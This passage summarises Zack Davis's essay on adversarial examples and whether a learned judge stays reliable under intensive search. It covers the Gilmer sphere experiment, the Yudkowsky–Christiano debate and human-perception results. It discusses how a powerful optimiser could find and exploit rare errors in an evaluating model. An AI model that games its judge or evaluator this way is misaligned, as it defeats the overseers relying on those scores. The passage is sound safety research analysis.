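If better training could make a judge reliable even under an intensive search, Soares's objection would be much weaker. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack Davis, 2024) examines what research on adversarial examples implies about this. Davis agrees with Grace that modern methods are unlikely to leave out one essential thing, but he warns that a judge can be right on almost every natural input and still be unsafe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones.

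An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which Davis describes, shows how a classifier can look perfect in testing and still have such errors. They trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet parts of its boundary crossed the spheres, so it had to misclassify some points on them. Random testing easily misses rare errors, whereas a search that follows the gradient can look for them directly. If one point in a billion is misclassified, 10 million random tests have only about a 1% chance of finding one.

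Davis presents the issue through a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

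An experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo makes Davis more hopeful about Christiano's view. They adversarially trained image classifiers with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then attacked them with budgets of up to 30. The L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130. A change of 30, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about 20 of its 256 brightness levels. The changes that fooled the classifiers also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

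This suggests that the trained classifiers and people draw the boundaries between some categories in similar places, even for images designed by an attacker. It doesn't show what would happen in a search without a limit, which is the case that worries Soares. The result is also a problem for anyone who hopes to copy human judgement into a machine, because a search can find images that mislead people too.

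One commenter on Davis's essay suspected that adversarial training only patches symptoms, by teaching a network to ignore particular features. The commenter also thought that networks rely too much on fine detail compared with people. Another replied that this difference shrinks with scale. One example cited in the discussion is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, which chose by shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Both commenters accepted that the match with people was incomplete, and the second said that adversarial examples still exist for such models.

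The first commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Adversarial training requires someone to specify which changes an attacker may make and what the correct answer is after each change. For photographs, researchers assume that a small change leaves the label the same. A system that searches over possible futures could change almost anything, and two similar plans may deserve very different scores. Asking people to score each new plan would be slow, and their judgements may also have exploitable errors.

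Another commenter doubted that the categories people care about have smooth boundaries. A tiny change to a business plan can change what the company does, and so whether it succeeds. Someone replied that a function from plans to profits still exists, and that the problem is the tools used to approximate it. The commenter answered that the function itself may be endlessly complicated, which would rarely matter for ordinary plans but could matter for a plan selected by a search.
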